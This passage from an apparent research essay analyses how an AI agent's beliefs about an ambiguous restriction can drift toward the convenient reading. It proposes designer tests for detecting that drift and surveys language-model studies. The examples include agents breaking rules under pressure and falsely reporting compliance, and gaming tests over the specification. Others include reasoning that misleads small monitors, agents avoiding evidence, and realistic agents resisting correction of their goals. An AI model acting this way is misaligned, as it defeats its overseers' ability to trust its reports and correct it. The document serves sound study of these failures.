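Suppose that, unlike in the cases above, the designer and the agent disagree about how likely each result is under each reading. The agent messages one pump operator at a time: "I plan to use the well. Reply if this is not allowed." If the lax reading is correct, nobody will object. The agent believes that if the strict reading is correct, each operator has a two in three chance of objecting. The designer knows that the operators rarely read their messages, and puts that chance at one in ten. Both treat the operators' replies as independent, given the correct reading.

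The agent considers silence three times as likely under the lax reading as under the strict one, so one silence raises its credence in the lax reading from 0.3 to 0.56. An objection would lower that credence to 0. The agent gives silence a probability of 0.53, so its expected credence stays at 0.3. But the designer gives silence a probability of 0.905, and so expects the agent's credence to rise to 0.51 on average.

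| Operators asked | Chance that all stay silent: agent's view | Chance that all stay silent: designer's view | Agent's credence if they do | Designer's credence if they do | Agent's later credence, as the designer expects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.055 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.061 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.067 | 0.68 |

The designer can now predict that the agent will become more permissive, even though the agent updates correctly and does not expect this itself. With a threshold of 0.6, two silences are enough for permission. The agent thinks there is an 11% chance of this if the strict reading is correct, and the designer thinks there is an 81% chance. Ville's inequality would cap this chance at 2/7 only if the agent were right about how often operators object.

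If the agent kept asking, somebody would probably object eventually. The designer expects the agent's credence to average only 0.17 after twenty messages. But an agent with a threshold of 0.6 would already be pumping after the second message.

The forecasts can also differ when the designer has extra information about the result. Suppose the designer overheard the former assistant telling a colleague that the well is fine. The designer may still give the lax reading a low credence, but now expects the agent to hear "lax" and move to 0.63.

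More evidence may not resolve a disagreement about what evidence means. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) study two people who see the same endless series of signals but are unsure how often each signal occurs in each state. Both learn the long-run frequency of the signals, but their conclusions about the state depend on how likely each person initially thought that frequency was in each state.

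Suppose that neither the agent nor the designer treats a single objection as conclusive, and that after hundreds of messages both know the operators stay silent 90% of the time. If the agent thought beforehand that this rate was four times as likely under the lax reading as under the other, its credence in the lax reading would settle at about 0.63. If the designer thought the rate equally likely under both readings, the designer's credence would stay at 0.05. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even vanishingly small uncertainty about the signals can leave a substantial disagreement in the long run. Whether it does depends on how each person spreads that uncertainty over unlikely frequencies.

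### What a run of favourable updates shows

Suppose the designer reads the agent's log in September and finds that every update about the well raised the agent's credence in the lax reading. That alone is weak evidence of a fault. In the search of the seven boxes, finding five empty boxes in a row would raise the agent's credence from 0.30 to 0.33, 0.38, 0.43, 0.50 and then 0.60. The agent gives this run a probability of 0.5, and even the designer gives it a probability of 0.32.

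Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. A Bayesian observer's credence that he will win rises slightly with each day that passes without a gaffe, until he either wins or makes one. They show that a single series of very small movements in belief cannot give good statistical grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that someone is Bayesian.

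Their main test adds up the squared changes in a person's credence. For a Bayesian with accurate beliefs about the evidence, the expected total equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, which they measure as credence × (1 − credence). Inquiries that start at 0.3 and end in certainty should therefore average a total of 0.21. A steady climb from 0.3 to 1 through seven empty boxes totals only about 0.11. The test is good at detecting people who keep changing their minds, but it can miss a drift in one direction, because the effects of an average rise at a credence of 0.3 and an equal one at 0.7 cancel out.

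The designer knows which reading would benefit the agent and can use this to choose a better test. Augenblick and Rabin suggest measuring movement towards a known point when the concern is motivated belief. If that point is certainty in the lax reading, the designer would calculate

(1 − credence before) × (credence after − credence before)

for each update and average the results over many separate inquiries. A clearly positive average would make bad luck an unlikely explanation. It would not show that the agent had updated incorrectly, because an agent with mistaken beliefs about its evidence can fail the same test.

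Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, shows that an observer can conclude little from credences alone. In his example, a person starts with a credence of 0.5 in a claim, then moves to 0.8 a quarter of the time and to 1 the rest of the time. Their credence always rises, but they may still be a Bayesian who expected a third kind of signal, which would have refuted the claim but never arrives. The irrigation agent is in much the same position when it waits for objections from operators who don't read their messages. Molavi proves that almost any pattern of updates can be explained this way, as long as the person never comes to believe something they had ruled out. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, similarly conclude that "anything goes" for laboratory subjects if researchers put no limits on how the subjects may have understood the experiment.

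The designer can narrow the possibilities by making the agent record, before each inquiry, how likely it thinks each result is under each reading. Suppose the agent has 20 independent restrictions, gives the lax reading of each a credence of 0.3, and asks one operator about each. It forecasts silence with probability 0.53 each time, but 18 operators stay silent. Under the agent's forecasts, the chance of 18 or more silences is less than 1 in 1,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

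The agent's initial credences in the lax readings may have been too low, in which case most of those readings are correct and its move towards them is justified. Or it may have overestimated how often operators object. To find out which, the designer could have the agent announce ten plans that everyone knows are forbidden, such as pumping straight from the middle of the river. If nine of those messages go unanswered, that result is over 1,000 times as likely under the designer's estimate of how often operators object as under the agent's. The agent's mistake would then be in its beliefs about how often operators stay silent.

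Biased updating would show up in how the agent's credence changes after each result. By the agent's recorded estimates, one silence should raise its credence from 0.3 to 0.56. If the logged credence is 0.65 instead, the agent has not followed Bayes' rule. The error could still be innocent, but an innocent error would not consistently favour the reading that benefits the agent. The designer should therefore check whether similar errors occur where the agent would gain from the strict reading, or where it has nothing to gain from either.

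An agent whose recorded estimates are self-serving is harder to catch. It might overrate the operators' attentiveness because it wants to use the well, then update correctly from that estimate. The designer could ask it about a message with the opposite default, so that silence favours the strict reading: "I will leave the well alone unless you reply that I may use it." If the agent thinks operators read the first kind of message but ignore the second, and can give no reason for the difference, its estimates probably depend on what it stands to gain.

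## Whether the agent has a reason to want the laxer reading

The irrigation agent can raise its chance of permission from 0.3 to 0.5 by stopping after five of the seven boxes, but it might still prefer to open all seven. Any version of the agent would be glad if the lax reading were true, because it could then save the crop without breaking its restriction. But it has a reason to choose misleading evidence only if it gains from believing the lax reading even when that reading is false.

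### Free evidence never lowers expected utility

In his 1967 note "On the Principle of Total Evidence", the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts, provided it updates by Conditionalization and maximises expected utility. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering Ayer's puzzle about why new evidence is worth having. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, which Brian Skyrms found in Cambridge in 1986, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

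Suppose an irrigation agent values actually keeping its restriction. It gains 1 by pumping if the lax reading is correct and loses 1.5 if the strict reading is correct. The loss is 1.5 because a breach subtracts 2.5, less than in the earlier examples, and the saved crop adds 1. Leaving the well alone is worth 0, so pumping breaks even when the agent's credence in the lax reading is 0.6.

Let u(a, r) be the value of act *a* when reading *r* is correct. If the agent acts now, the most it can expect is

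max over a of Σ P(r) × u(a, r)

If it runs an experiment first, it can choose the best act after each result, and expects

Σ P(Eᵢ) × [max over a of Σ P(r | Eᵢ) × u(a, r)] = Σ [max over a of Σ P(r and Eᵢ) × u(a, r)]

For each reading, the probabilities P(r and Eᵢ) add up to P(r), the same step that proves conservation of expected evidence. The two expressions therefore contain the same terms, but an agent that acts now must pick one act for all the results. An agent that sees the result first could pick that same act every time and do equally well, or switch when another act is better. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, describe this as comparing a sum of maxima with a maximum of sums.

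If the agent asks the designer's former assistant, who is right 80% of the time, the terms are:

| | Assistant answers "lax" | Assistant answers "strict" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.24 − 0.14 × 1.5 = 0.03 | 0.06 − 0.56 × 1.5 = −0.78 | −0.75 |
| Leave the well alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better act for each answer | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

The agent gets 0 if it leaves the well alone without asking, and expects 0.03 if it asks first. Averaged over the possible results, the expected value of pumping is −0.75 whatever experiment the agent runs, so the whole gain comes from choosing the act after hearing the answer. The gain is zero only if some single act is at least as good as any other after every possible result.

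The theorem has exceptions. Ahmed and Salow imagine two bets on the kind of unmarked clock described earlier, one that the hand points to an odd minute and one that it points to an even one. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar. If the hand points to 53, someone who looks will see evidence for "even", because two of the three positions they cannot rule out are even. They know in advance that looking would lead them to buy the losing bet wherever the hand points, so they should refuse to look.

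The two clocks that raise the irrigation agent's credence above 0.6 only when the strict reading is correct would have the same effect. The agent would expect to lose 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 by looking. A defender of the access principle would deny that a rational agent could be in either case. Good's theorem also assumes that looking does not change the facts that the agent's success depends on, so it does not cover an agent that can change its target by arranging a dusk inspection.

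### Two agents with the same boxes

We can compare the agent that values the restriction with a threshold agent, which gains 1 from pumping under either reading and leaves the well alone only while its credence is below 0.6. Both agents start with a credence of 0.3 and update correctly.

| Inquiry | Chance of reaching 0.6 | Value to the agent that values the restriction | Value to the threshold agent |
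|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open five boxes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ask the assistant | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Open all seven boxes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two agents rank the three inquiries in opposite orders. For the agent that values the restriction, finding five empty boxes brings its credence to 0.6. Pumping is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0, so the five-box search is worth nothing to it. Opening all seven boxes is worth 0.3, because the agent will then pump exactly when the designer meant to allow pumping. The threshold agent prefers to stop at five, and would give up as much as 0.2 of the crop's value to avoid searching all seven.

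Self-deception would be even worse for the agent that values the restriction. If it follows the earlier plan of deleting every "strict" answer and forgetting the deletion, it pumps in 64% of all cases and pumps wrongfully in 34% of all cases. The plan is worth about 0.30 − 0.34 × 1.5 = −0.21 to this agent and 0.64 to the threshold agent.

A designer who did not know which agent the farm had bought could offer to open the last two boxes after the first five turned out empty. The agent that values the restriction would accept, because the offer is worth 0.6 to it at that point. The threshold agent would refuse if it could, unless it suspected a test and had something to gain by passing.

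### Evidence an agent would pay to avoid

Engineers have met the threshold agent's problem in building regulation. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, consider a manager who must repair a structure once its probability of failure passes a set level. If the manager would rather accept the risk than make the repair, inspecting a structure still below that level can only leave the manager worse off, because the result may force a repair. A rational manager may therefore turn down a free inspection, and may even pay to prevent one.

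A rule that forbids an act in a certain state of the world is easy to include in an agent's utilities by giving that act a very large loss in that state. Pozzi and colleagues point out that this does not work for a rule that depends on what the agent believes. They write the value of evidence to an agent under such a rule as

value without the rule + expected cost of the rule now − expected cost of the rule after looking

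Without the rule, the threshold agent would always pump, so evidence would be worth nothing to it. At a credence of 0.3, the agent loses the whole crop because of the rule, and it expects to lose half as much after opening five boxes. The five-box search is therefore worth 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If those boxes are empty, the rule causes no loss, but opening the other two would bring a 40% chance of finding the letter, so that inspection is worth −0.4.

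Opening only one of the two remaining boxes is worth −0.2, so a little information is bad for this agent and complete information is worse. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) found the same ordering in a planning problem with a limit on the probability of breaking a constraint. Good's proof requires that the agent be free to ignore what it learns. The threshold agent cannot avoid the loss by deciding to ignore the letter, because the rule responds to its credence. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) similarly shows that free information can hurt agents that have a range of probabilities instead of exact ones, but only if they must act on it.

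The rule can also make trivial evidence very valuable. If the threshold agent's credence is 0.59, a source that is right only 52% of the time has about a 50% chance of raising it above 0.6, so consulting that source is worth half the crop. The same source is worth about 0.01 to the agent that values the restriction.

Pozzi and colleagues recommend changing what the agent stands to lose. If the designer fined the threshold agent 2.5 whenever it took river water, it would have the same payoffs as the agent that values the restriction, and the threshold would become redundant. Someone would have to establish afterwards what the designer had meant, though, and an agent that pays only when caught has a reason to hide the hose. Alternatively, the charge could depend on the agent's own credence. A charge of 2.5 × (1 − credence) for pumping would leave it with

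1 − 2.5 × (1 − credence) = 2.5 × credence − 1.5

The agent that values the restriction expects this payoff from pumping at the same credence, and it can receive the payoff without anyone settling what "the river" means. But an agent that could tamper with its own credence could set it to 1 and lose nothing.

Either charge replaces the threshold agent with a different agent. Jagannathan (1985) restated planning problems like Blau's with a utility function and found that information did not have negative value. *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* similarly objects that the restated problem is not equivalent to the original, so Blau's example stands.

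People sometimes have a motive between those of the two agents. Chen and Heese (2020) describe people who want to feel moral, whether or not their decisions are moral. New information can help them because it may suggest that the selfish choice is also the moral one. An irrigation agent with this motive would dislike thinking that it had taken river water, but a false belief in the lax reading would satisfy it. *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning* (Deimen and Rivera Mora, 2026) studies agents that choose their own beliefs. More information can often make these agents worse off if their reasoning is constrained, but never if it is unconstrained.

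### Judging a new concept by present values

So far, both agents have kept the same concept of a river. The successor with the flow model could instead stop weighting the three translations as it does now and use only the channel translation, which would lower the chance of a breach from 0.7 to 0.1.

An influential argument holds that an agent that values its restriction would refuse this change. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because its present goals are more likely to succeed if its future self still pursues them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this is true. In one of their models, the agent chooses at every step both what to do in the world and which utility function to use from then on. They distinguish three ways of judging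 that choice, and each gives a different verdict on the channel translation:

| Type of agent | Expects to pump after the change? | Standard it uses to judge the pumping | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Yes | The channel translation | 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.75 |
| Ignorant | No | Its present weights | 0 |
| Realistic | Yes | Its present weights | 0.3 − 0.7 × 1.5 = −0.75 |

All three agents assign a value of 0 to keeping the present weights. The hedonistic agent therefore adopts the channel translation, as it would adopt any standard that gave it a higher score. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a chess agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The ignorant agent overlooks how the change would affect its later behaviour, so it is indifferent and may make the change by accident, while the realistic agent refuses it.

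Everitt and colleagues' proof for realistic agents rules out bad successors one step at a time. If the agent chose a successor that would act worse, by the agent's present utility function, after some observation that might occur, the value of that choice would be lower than the value of leaving its policy alone, because the value is an average over all possible observations. An agent that chooses optimally will therefore not make that choice. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement has no reason to change its utility function. Their proof extends this result to every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

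The result preserves only what the agent values. A realistic threshold agent values the crop, and the channel translation would raise to 0.9 its credence that it is allowed to pump. The change is worth 1 by the agent's present values, so the agent makes it.

### Which concept does the judging

The realistic agent rejected the channel translation because it put the chance of a breach at 0.7. That figure came from its weights on the three translations, so it had already decided how to apply "river water" to the flow model. This is the problem with using present values to choose a translation. As de Blanc argues, an agent whose utility function refers to its old model cannot evaluate anything in the new one or plan until it has translated that function.

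Suppose the agent had no weights and tried to use its present values to judge each translation. Pumping is worth 0.75 by the channel translation, −0.5 by the 30-day translation and −1.5 by the catchment translation. An agent that already used one of these translations would want to keep it, but an agent without one would have no way to choose its first.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem because they define utility over the history of the agent's actions and observations, which doesn't change when the agent adopts a new model of the world. The theorem is correct for such agents, but it doesn't settle what an agent with a goal about rivers should do when its model no longer contains rivers.

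A defender of the argument could reply that the old agent can judge the change before it happens. It knows what a well and a pump are, and can predict that a successor with the channel translation would pump. In its own terms, pumping has a 0.7 chance of breaking the restriction, so it should refuse to create that successor. This reply works as long as the old model can describe the successor's actions and their consequences.

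The old model can also be too permissive. Suppose the old agent classes the water in a borehole two kilometres from the bank as "other water" and values pumping it at 1. The flow model shows that this water would have reached the channel within 30 days. Pumping it therefore breaks the restriction under the 30-day and catchment translations, which have a combined weight of 0.8, so its expected value is 0.2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −1. An agent that judged only by its old concepts would pump the water and never discover the problem.

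London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, show that an agent can sometimes gain, by its own present standards, from working out its values in more detail. In their model, the agent divides a broad act into more specific ones that it may value differently. They assume that its present value for the broad act equals the value it expects to give that act after reflection:

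U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two specific acts, and *q* is the probability of the first given that the agent does one of them. Suppose the irrigation agent expects to distinguish pumping after rain, worth 0.6, from pumping in a drought, worth −1.2. If a quarter of its pumping would follow rain, the average is still −0.75. But once the agent makes the distinction, it can pump only after rain, which is better than leaving the well alone.

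Such an agent has a reason to examine its restriction closely without wanting a laxer reading of it. Under the assumed equation, it cannot expect pumping in general to look better later. But the theorem does not show that the equation will hold for a successor with new concepts. The theorem also applies most naturally when each new distinction divides an old category, and the flow model has no category of river water to divide.

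### Facts about the design that would settle the question

A designer could avoid translation by defining the restriction in terms of sensor readings, for example by making the agent lose 1.5 whenever a gauge in the channel shows a drop. The argument from present values would then apply in full, and the agent would have no reason to adopt a utility function that ignored the gauge. The agent might still interfere with the gauge itself. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess agent would leave its utility function alone but might alter the program that reports the state of the board.

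If the restriction refers to the world itself, whether the agent has a reason to want the laxer reading depends partly on whether the designer has supplied a rule for translating the restriction into new models. De Blanc proposes translating the goal into every candidate model before the agent is switched on. The translation would then be part of the agent's present values, so a realistic agent would defend it, whereas an agent that has to invent the rule after its model changes has nothing comparable to defend.

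The agent's goal might instead be to do whatever the designer meant. The right translation is then a fact the agent can discover, and Good's theorem applies to the search. A definite answer from the designer would have a 0.2 chance of showing that only the channel counts. Pumping would then be worth 0.75, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.15 for the answer. If the designer never meant anything definite about groundwater, there is no answer to find. A realistic agent would keep its present weights simply because it uses them to judge any others.

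That loyalty is a problem if the weights are wrong. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function, and that an agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to stop learning. An agent committed to the catchment translation would try to keep it even after the designer explained that only the channel mattered, whereas an agent whose goal was to follow the designer's meaning would treat the explanation as evidence of that meaning.

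This argument assumes that the agent chooses whether to change. In Everitt and colleagues' model, changing the utility function is an action, and the agent knows what the action will do. They name relaxing that assumption as an important next step. A learning algorithm may instead alter an agent's concepts gradually, without the agent comparing the old ones with the new. On the farm, the owners installed the new model over the winter, so the old agent could not have refused the channel translation even if it had valued it at −0.75.

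## Evidence from language models, and correcting for a known bias

We could write down the irrigation agent's credences and values because we invented them. A language model does not come with specified credences or values. Its developers train it on examples and rewards, and nothing in that process guarantees that it updates by Conditionalization. We therefore need experiments to find out whether such a model drifts towards convenient readings of its limits.

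### Training that conflicts with later instructions

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to give one kind of answer, then gave it written principles that called for the opposite kind. They call such a set of principles a constitution. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, so they could see how it dealt with the conflict. They tested five combinations:

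| Test material | What training rewarded | What the constitution asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 300 harmful requests | Complying | Avoiding harm |
| 288 choices between a safe and a risky option | The safe option | The risky option |
| The same choices | The risky option | The safe option |
| 299 choices between a reward now and a larger one later | The reward now | The later reward |
| The same choices | The later reward | The reward now |

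For each training example, the model generated 16 responses. A second copy of Llama scored responses to the harmful requests from 1 (complete refusal) to 10 (complete compliance). In the other settings, a response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 otherwise. Howe and Carroll labelled the highest-scoring response good and the lowest bad, trained the model on those labels, and repeated the process for ten rounds with fresh responses. They set aside about 60 examples in each setting for testing.

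The model usually reached the maximum reward within ten rounds. In all five settings, it followed the constitution less often on the test examples as training went on, and its reasoning changed too. One request was for ways to get illegal drugs without being caught. After one round of training, the model's reasoning treated this as harmful and included a plan to reply about the dangers of drugs. After four rounds, its reasoning was that the request did not explicitly promote hate or harm towards any person or group, so it did not directly violate the principle of harmlessness, and the plan was to give an overview of ways to get the drugs. The principle had not changed, and it explicitly ruled out dangerous and illegal content.

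Howe and Carroll used a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The scores rose during training in every setting. As a check, one of the researchers rated 50 responses from one setting on the same scale. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46.

Howe and Carroll then tested whether a monitor would notice when the model broke its constitution. The monitor was an untrained copy of the same small Llama model. They counted the cases where it caught the violation when shown only the final answer, but approved the same answer when also shown the reasoning. These cases became more common over training in all five settings. When they used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, the reasoning misled it in at most 2 of 60 cases, however long the model had trained. They do not consider changing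 the monitor a full solution, because AI companies often use small monitors to save time and money.

The prompts may have encouraged some of the rationalisation. In the four settings about choices, the prompt asked the model which option it wanted, then told it to explain how each principle supported that option. When Howe and Carroll tried prompts that simply told the model to apply the constitution, it complied more often, but its compliance still fell over training in most settings. They ran each experiment once, and every training example rewarded behaviour that the constitution would later oppose. They leave open whether a training set in which only 5% of responses were problematic would have a similar effect.

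The experiment did not measure credences, so it cannot show whether the model came to believe a narrower reading of the principles or learned an answer and produced reasoning to fit it. Conservation of expected evidence would not rule out either change, because training altered the model without giving it evidence about what the principles meant. An irrigation agent rewarded for every litre it pumped could change in the same way.

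### Beliefs that fail to average out

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models against the martingale property directly in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave a model examples in the prompt, let it invent further data points from its own predictions, and then had it predict again. Invented data contain no new information, so the predictions should stay the same on average. In three experiments with artificial data, they found violations in models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held over short runs of invented data, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The irrigation agent would make a similar error if imagining what twenty pump operators might say changed, on average, its credence in the lax reading.

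He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked at reasoning in ordinary language. They asked six models to forecast events, judge contested opinions from an online debate forum, and decide whether a conference should accept a research paper. A separate model read each stage of the reasoning and estimated, from 0 to 1, how much confidence it expressed. He and colleagues then fitted a line to the changes:

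later belief − earlier belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error

The Martingale Score is β₁, the slope of that line. A positive score means the reasoner tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. With a score of 0.1, for example, the average change in a belief at 0.8 would be 0.06 higher than in a belief at 0.2. For a Bayesian whose beliefs matched the evidence, the score would be zero.

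When models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for research papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Across all the experiments, a prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference to the average, which was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with no prompt. Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that the models were not simply moving towards the truth from overly cautious starting points.

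This is a bias towards what the model already believes, which need not be what would benefit it. The irrigation agent starts at 0.3, so this kind of bias could make it more confident in the strict reading. The Martingale Score could also miss self-serving drift completely. Suppose one reasoner moves away from 0.5 in whichever direction it already leans, and another raises its credence in the lax reading by 0.1 whatever that credence was:

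| Earlier credence in the lax reading | Average change, entrenched reasoner | Average change, self-serving reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 0.7 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Martingale Score | 0.1 | 0 |

The self-serving reasoner gets a perfect score because its drift appears in β₀, not in the slope. To detect the drift, a researcher would have to average the movement towards the reading that benefits the model, as the designer could do with the irrigation agent's log. A fair test would also vary the benefit, for example by giving the model the same instruction about the river in a wet summer and in a dry one, and checking whether its credence in that reading rose more in the dry one. Neither He et al. nor Falck et al. varied what the models stood to gain.

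Errors in measuring beliefs can also distort the score. If the judge's estimate of an earlier belief is too high by chance, the next change will look too low, which pushes the slope below zero. For example, if a model's beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, a perfect Bayesian would score about −0.06 instead of 0. Such random errors would therefore make entrenchment look weaker than it is. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the score to agents working on biochemical tasks and corrects for this problem.

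In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid using a judge by reading the model's exact probabilities for each answer to a multiple-choice question. They had a small Llama model answer the same question many times in sequence, with its earlier answers visible. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Giving it five independently sampled answers at the start removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

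In long interactions, a model may also respond too little to evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares a larger Llama model's belief updates with the correct Bayesian ones during repeated games. The model's updates were about the right size early on and too small later. An irrigation agent with this fault would be equally slow to accept a letter allowing use of the well and a letter forbidding it.

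These experiments show that we cannot assume language models have the property the theorem's protection depends on, but they don't establish that the models' beliefs drift in the direction that would benefit the models.

### Breaking a rule and reading it differently

An agent that breaks a rule may have decided that the rule did not apply, misidentified what the rule protected, or known that the rule applied and broken it anyway. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about how common these explanations are. They built 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent can complete its task only by breaking a rule, such as a requirement for a second signature on a payment. In one version the user states the rule, and in another the agent has to find it in an internal document.

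They tested 12 models that anyone can download, with and without pressure to finish. The pressure was an instruction to complete the task and, whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message telling it to keep going, up to six times. Pressure raised the average violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in a document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user stated it. The models varied widely. Under pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke rules in documents 89.7% of the time and GLM 5.3 did so 1.0% of the time.

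The agents had usually seen the rule. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then classified 178 violations from tasks where the same agent had complied without the pressure. The agents often gave more than one reason:

| Reason the agent gave | Share of violations |
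|---|---|
| The user's goal | 83% |
| The instruction to complete the task | 42% |
| An automatic message to continue | 37% |
| An exception to the rule applies | 30% |
| The tool allows the action | 23% |

Only the claim that an exception applies is clearly similar to a lax reading of the rule. An agent that breaks a rule because of the user's goal may still think the rule applies. In another 37 of the 178 cases, the agent broke the rule by mistake or while running what it took to be a test.

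A model may even appeal to an exception without having changed its belief. In one scenario, a university research grant needed two signatures and had only one. The payment tool offered an alternative route, which the written procedure reserved for payments returned by the bank. The model, Gemma 4 12B, stopped twice. After the second automatic message, it noted in its reasoning that the route was only for returned payments, used it anyway, and reported that it had followed the documentation. The misreading therefore appeared only in the report. When the user stated the same rule, the model kept refusing to pay throughout all six messages.

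Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that agents come to treat firm limits as negotiable when they cannot complete a task within them, and that models with stronger reasoning are better at constructing justifications. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) gives an example in which an agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using air travel. After finding that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, the agent decides to book a flight "as an exception". The rule had no exceptions, and the agent had just described it as strict, so its credence that flying was forbidden may not have changed. The theorem constrains only how an agent expects its credences to change, so it would not apply if the irrigation agent pumped from the well while still giving the strict reading a credence of 0.7.

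Published reports of real incidents leave the same uncertainty. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's August 2026 report on an incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They write that agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up and increasingly turned to forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve. Their account does not describe how the agents interpreted the limits.

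*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) comes closer to testing interpretation because its original instruction was ambiguous. It told agents to write a program "according to the specification" and said the work would be accepted when all the tests passed, but one test contradicted the specification. Five models satisfied the test instead of the specification in 88% of the relevant runs. When the researchers clarified the instruction, the same models never did this, and added pressure made no difference.

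One model reasoned that the tests must be "the source of truth" because it could not modify them. It may have sincerely read an unclear instruction this way, or it may have favoured this reading because following the tests was also the way to pass. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that removing the ambiguity was enough to stop the behaviour. On the farm, the designer could remove the ambiguity by adding "or from the well" to the instruction.

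### Discounting a biased conclusion

A reasoner that knows it favours the lax reading can correct for this by treating its own conclusion as evidence from an unreliable source. Suppose the irrigation agent thinks hard about what the designer meant. If the lax reading is correct, it will conclude "lax" 90% of the time. If the strict reading is correct, it will still conclude "lax" 60% of the time, because it wants to save the crop. When it reaches that conclusion, its credence should be

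0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

So an argument that seems convincing to the agent should raise its credence only from 0.30 to 0.39. If the agent concludes "strict" instead, its credence should fall to 0.03 / 0.31, or about 0.10. The probability-weighted average of the two credences is still 0.30.

An agent unaware of its bias might assume that its reasoning was right 90% of the time under either reading. Its credence in the lax reading would then be 0.79 after concluding "lax" and 0.05 after concluding "strict". Since it would conclude "lax" 69% of the time, its credence would average about 0.56. The correction removes this drift without requiring the agent to reason any better.

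Thinking again would help only if the agent's errors were independent. Four independent "lax" conclusions would raise its credence to 0.68. But an agent that wants the crop saved will probably find the same argument attractive each time. If it always repeated its first answer, its credence would stay at 0.39.

The right correction depends on the reasoner. Lee and colleagues also ran versions of their scenarios in which the same action was allowed, so we can compare how often each model acted when it was permitted to and when it was not. If an onlooker starts with a credence of 0.3 that an action is allowed, and learns only that the model took it, these rates determine how far the onlooker's credence should move:

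| Model, without pressure to finish | Acts when allowed | Acts when a document forbids it | Onlooker's credence that the action is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.4% | 64.9% | 0.34 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.8% | 60.3% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.8% | 5.7% | 0.87 |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.3% | 0.5% | 0.99 |

Muse Glimmer's rates are close to the irrigation agent's. The rates measure actions, not beliefs, so they show how much to infer from what a model does, whatever its reasons. A discount that is right for Muse Glimmer would be far too large for GLM 5.3.

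Estimating such rates takes many cases in which someone later establishes the correct reading. Suppose the strict reading turned out to be correct in 20 recorded cases, and the agent had concluded "lax" in 12 of them. Its true error rate in such cases could plausibly be anything from about 36% to 81%. If the 90% figure is accurate, its credence after concluding "lax" should then be between 0.52 (at 36%) and 0.32 (at 81%), which is too low to meet a permission threshold of 0.6. The agent's bias might also be stronger in a drought than in the recorded cases.

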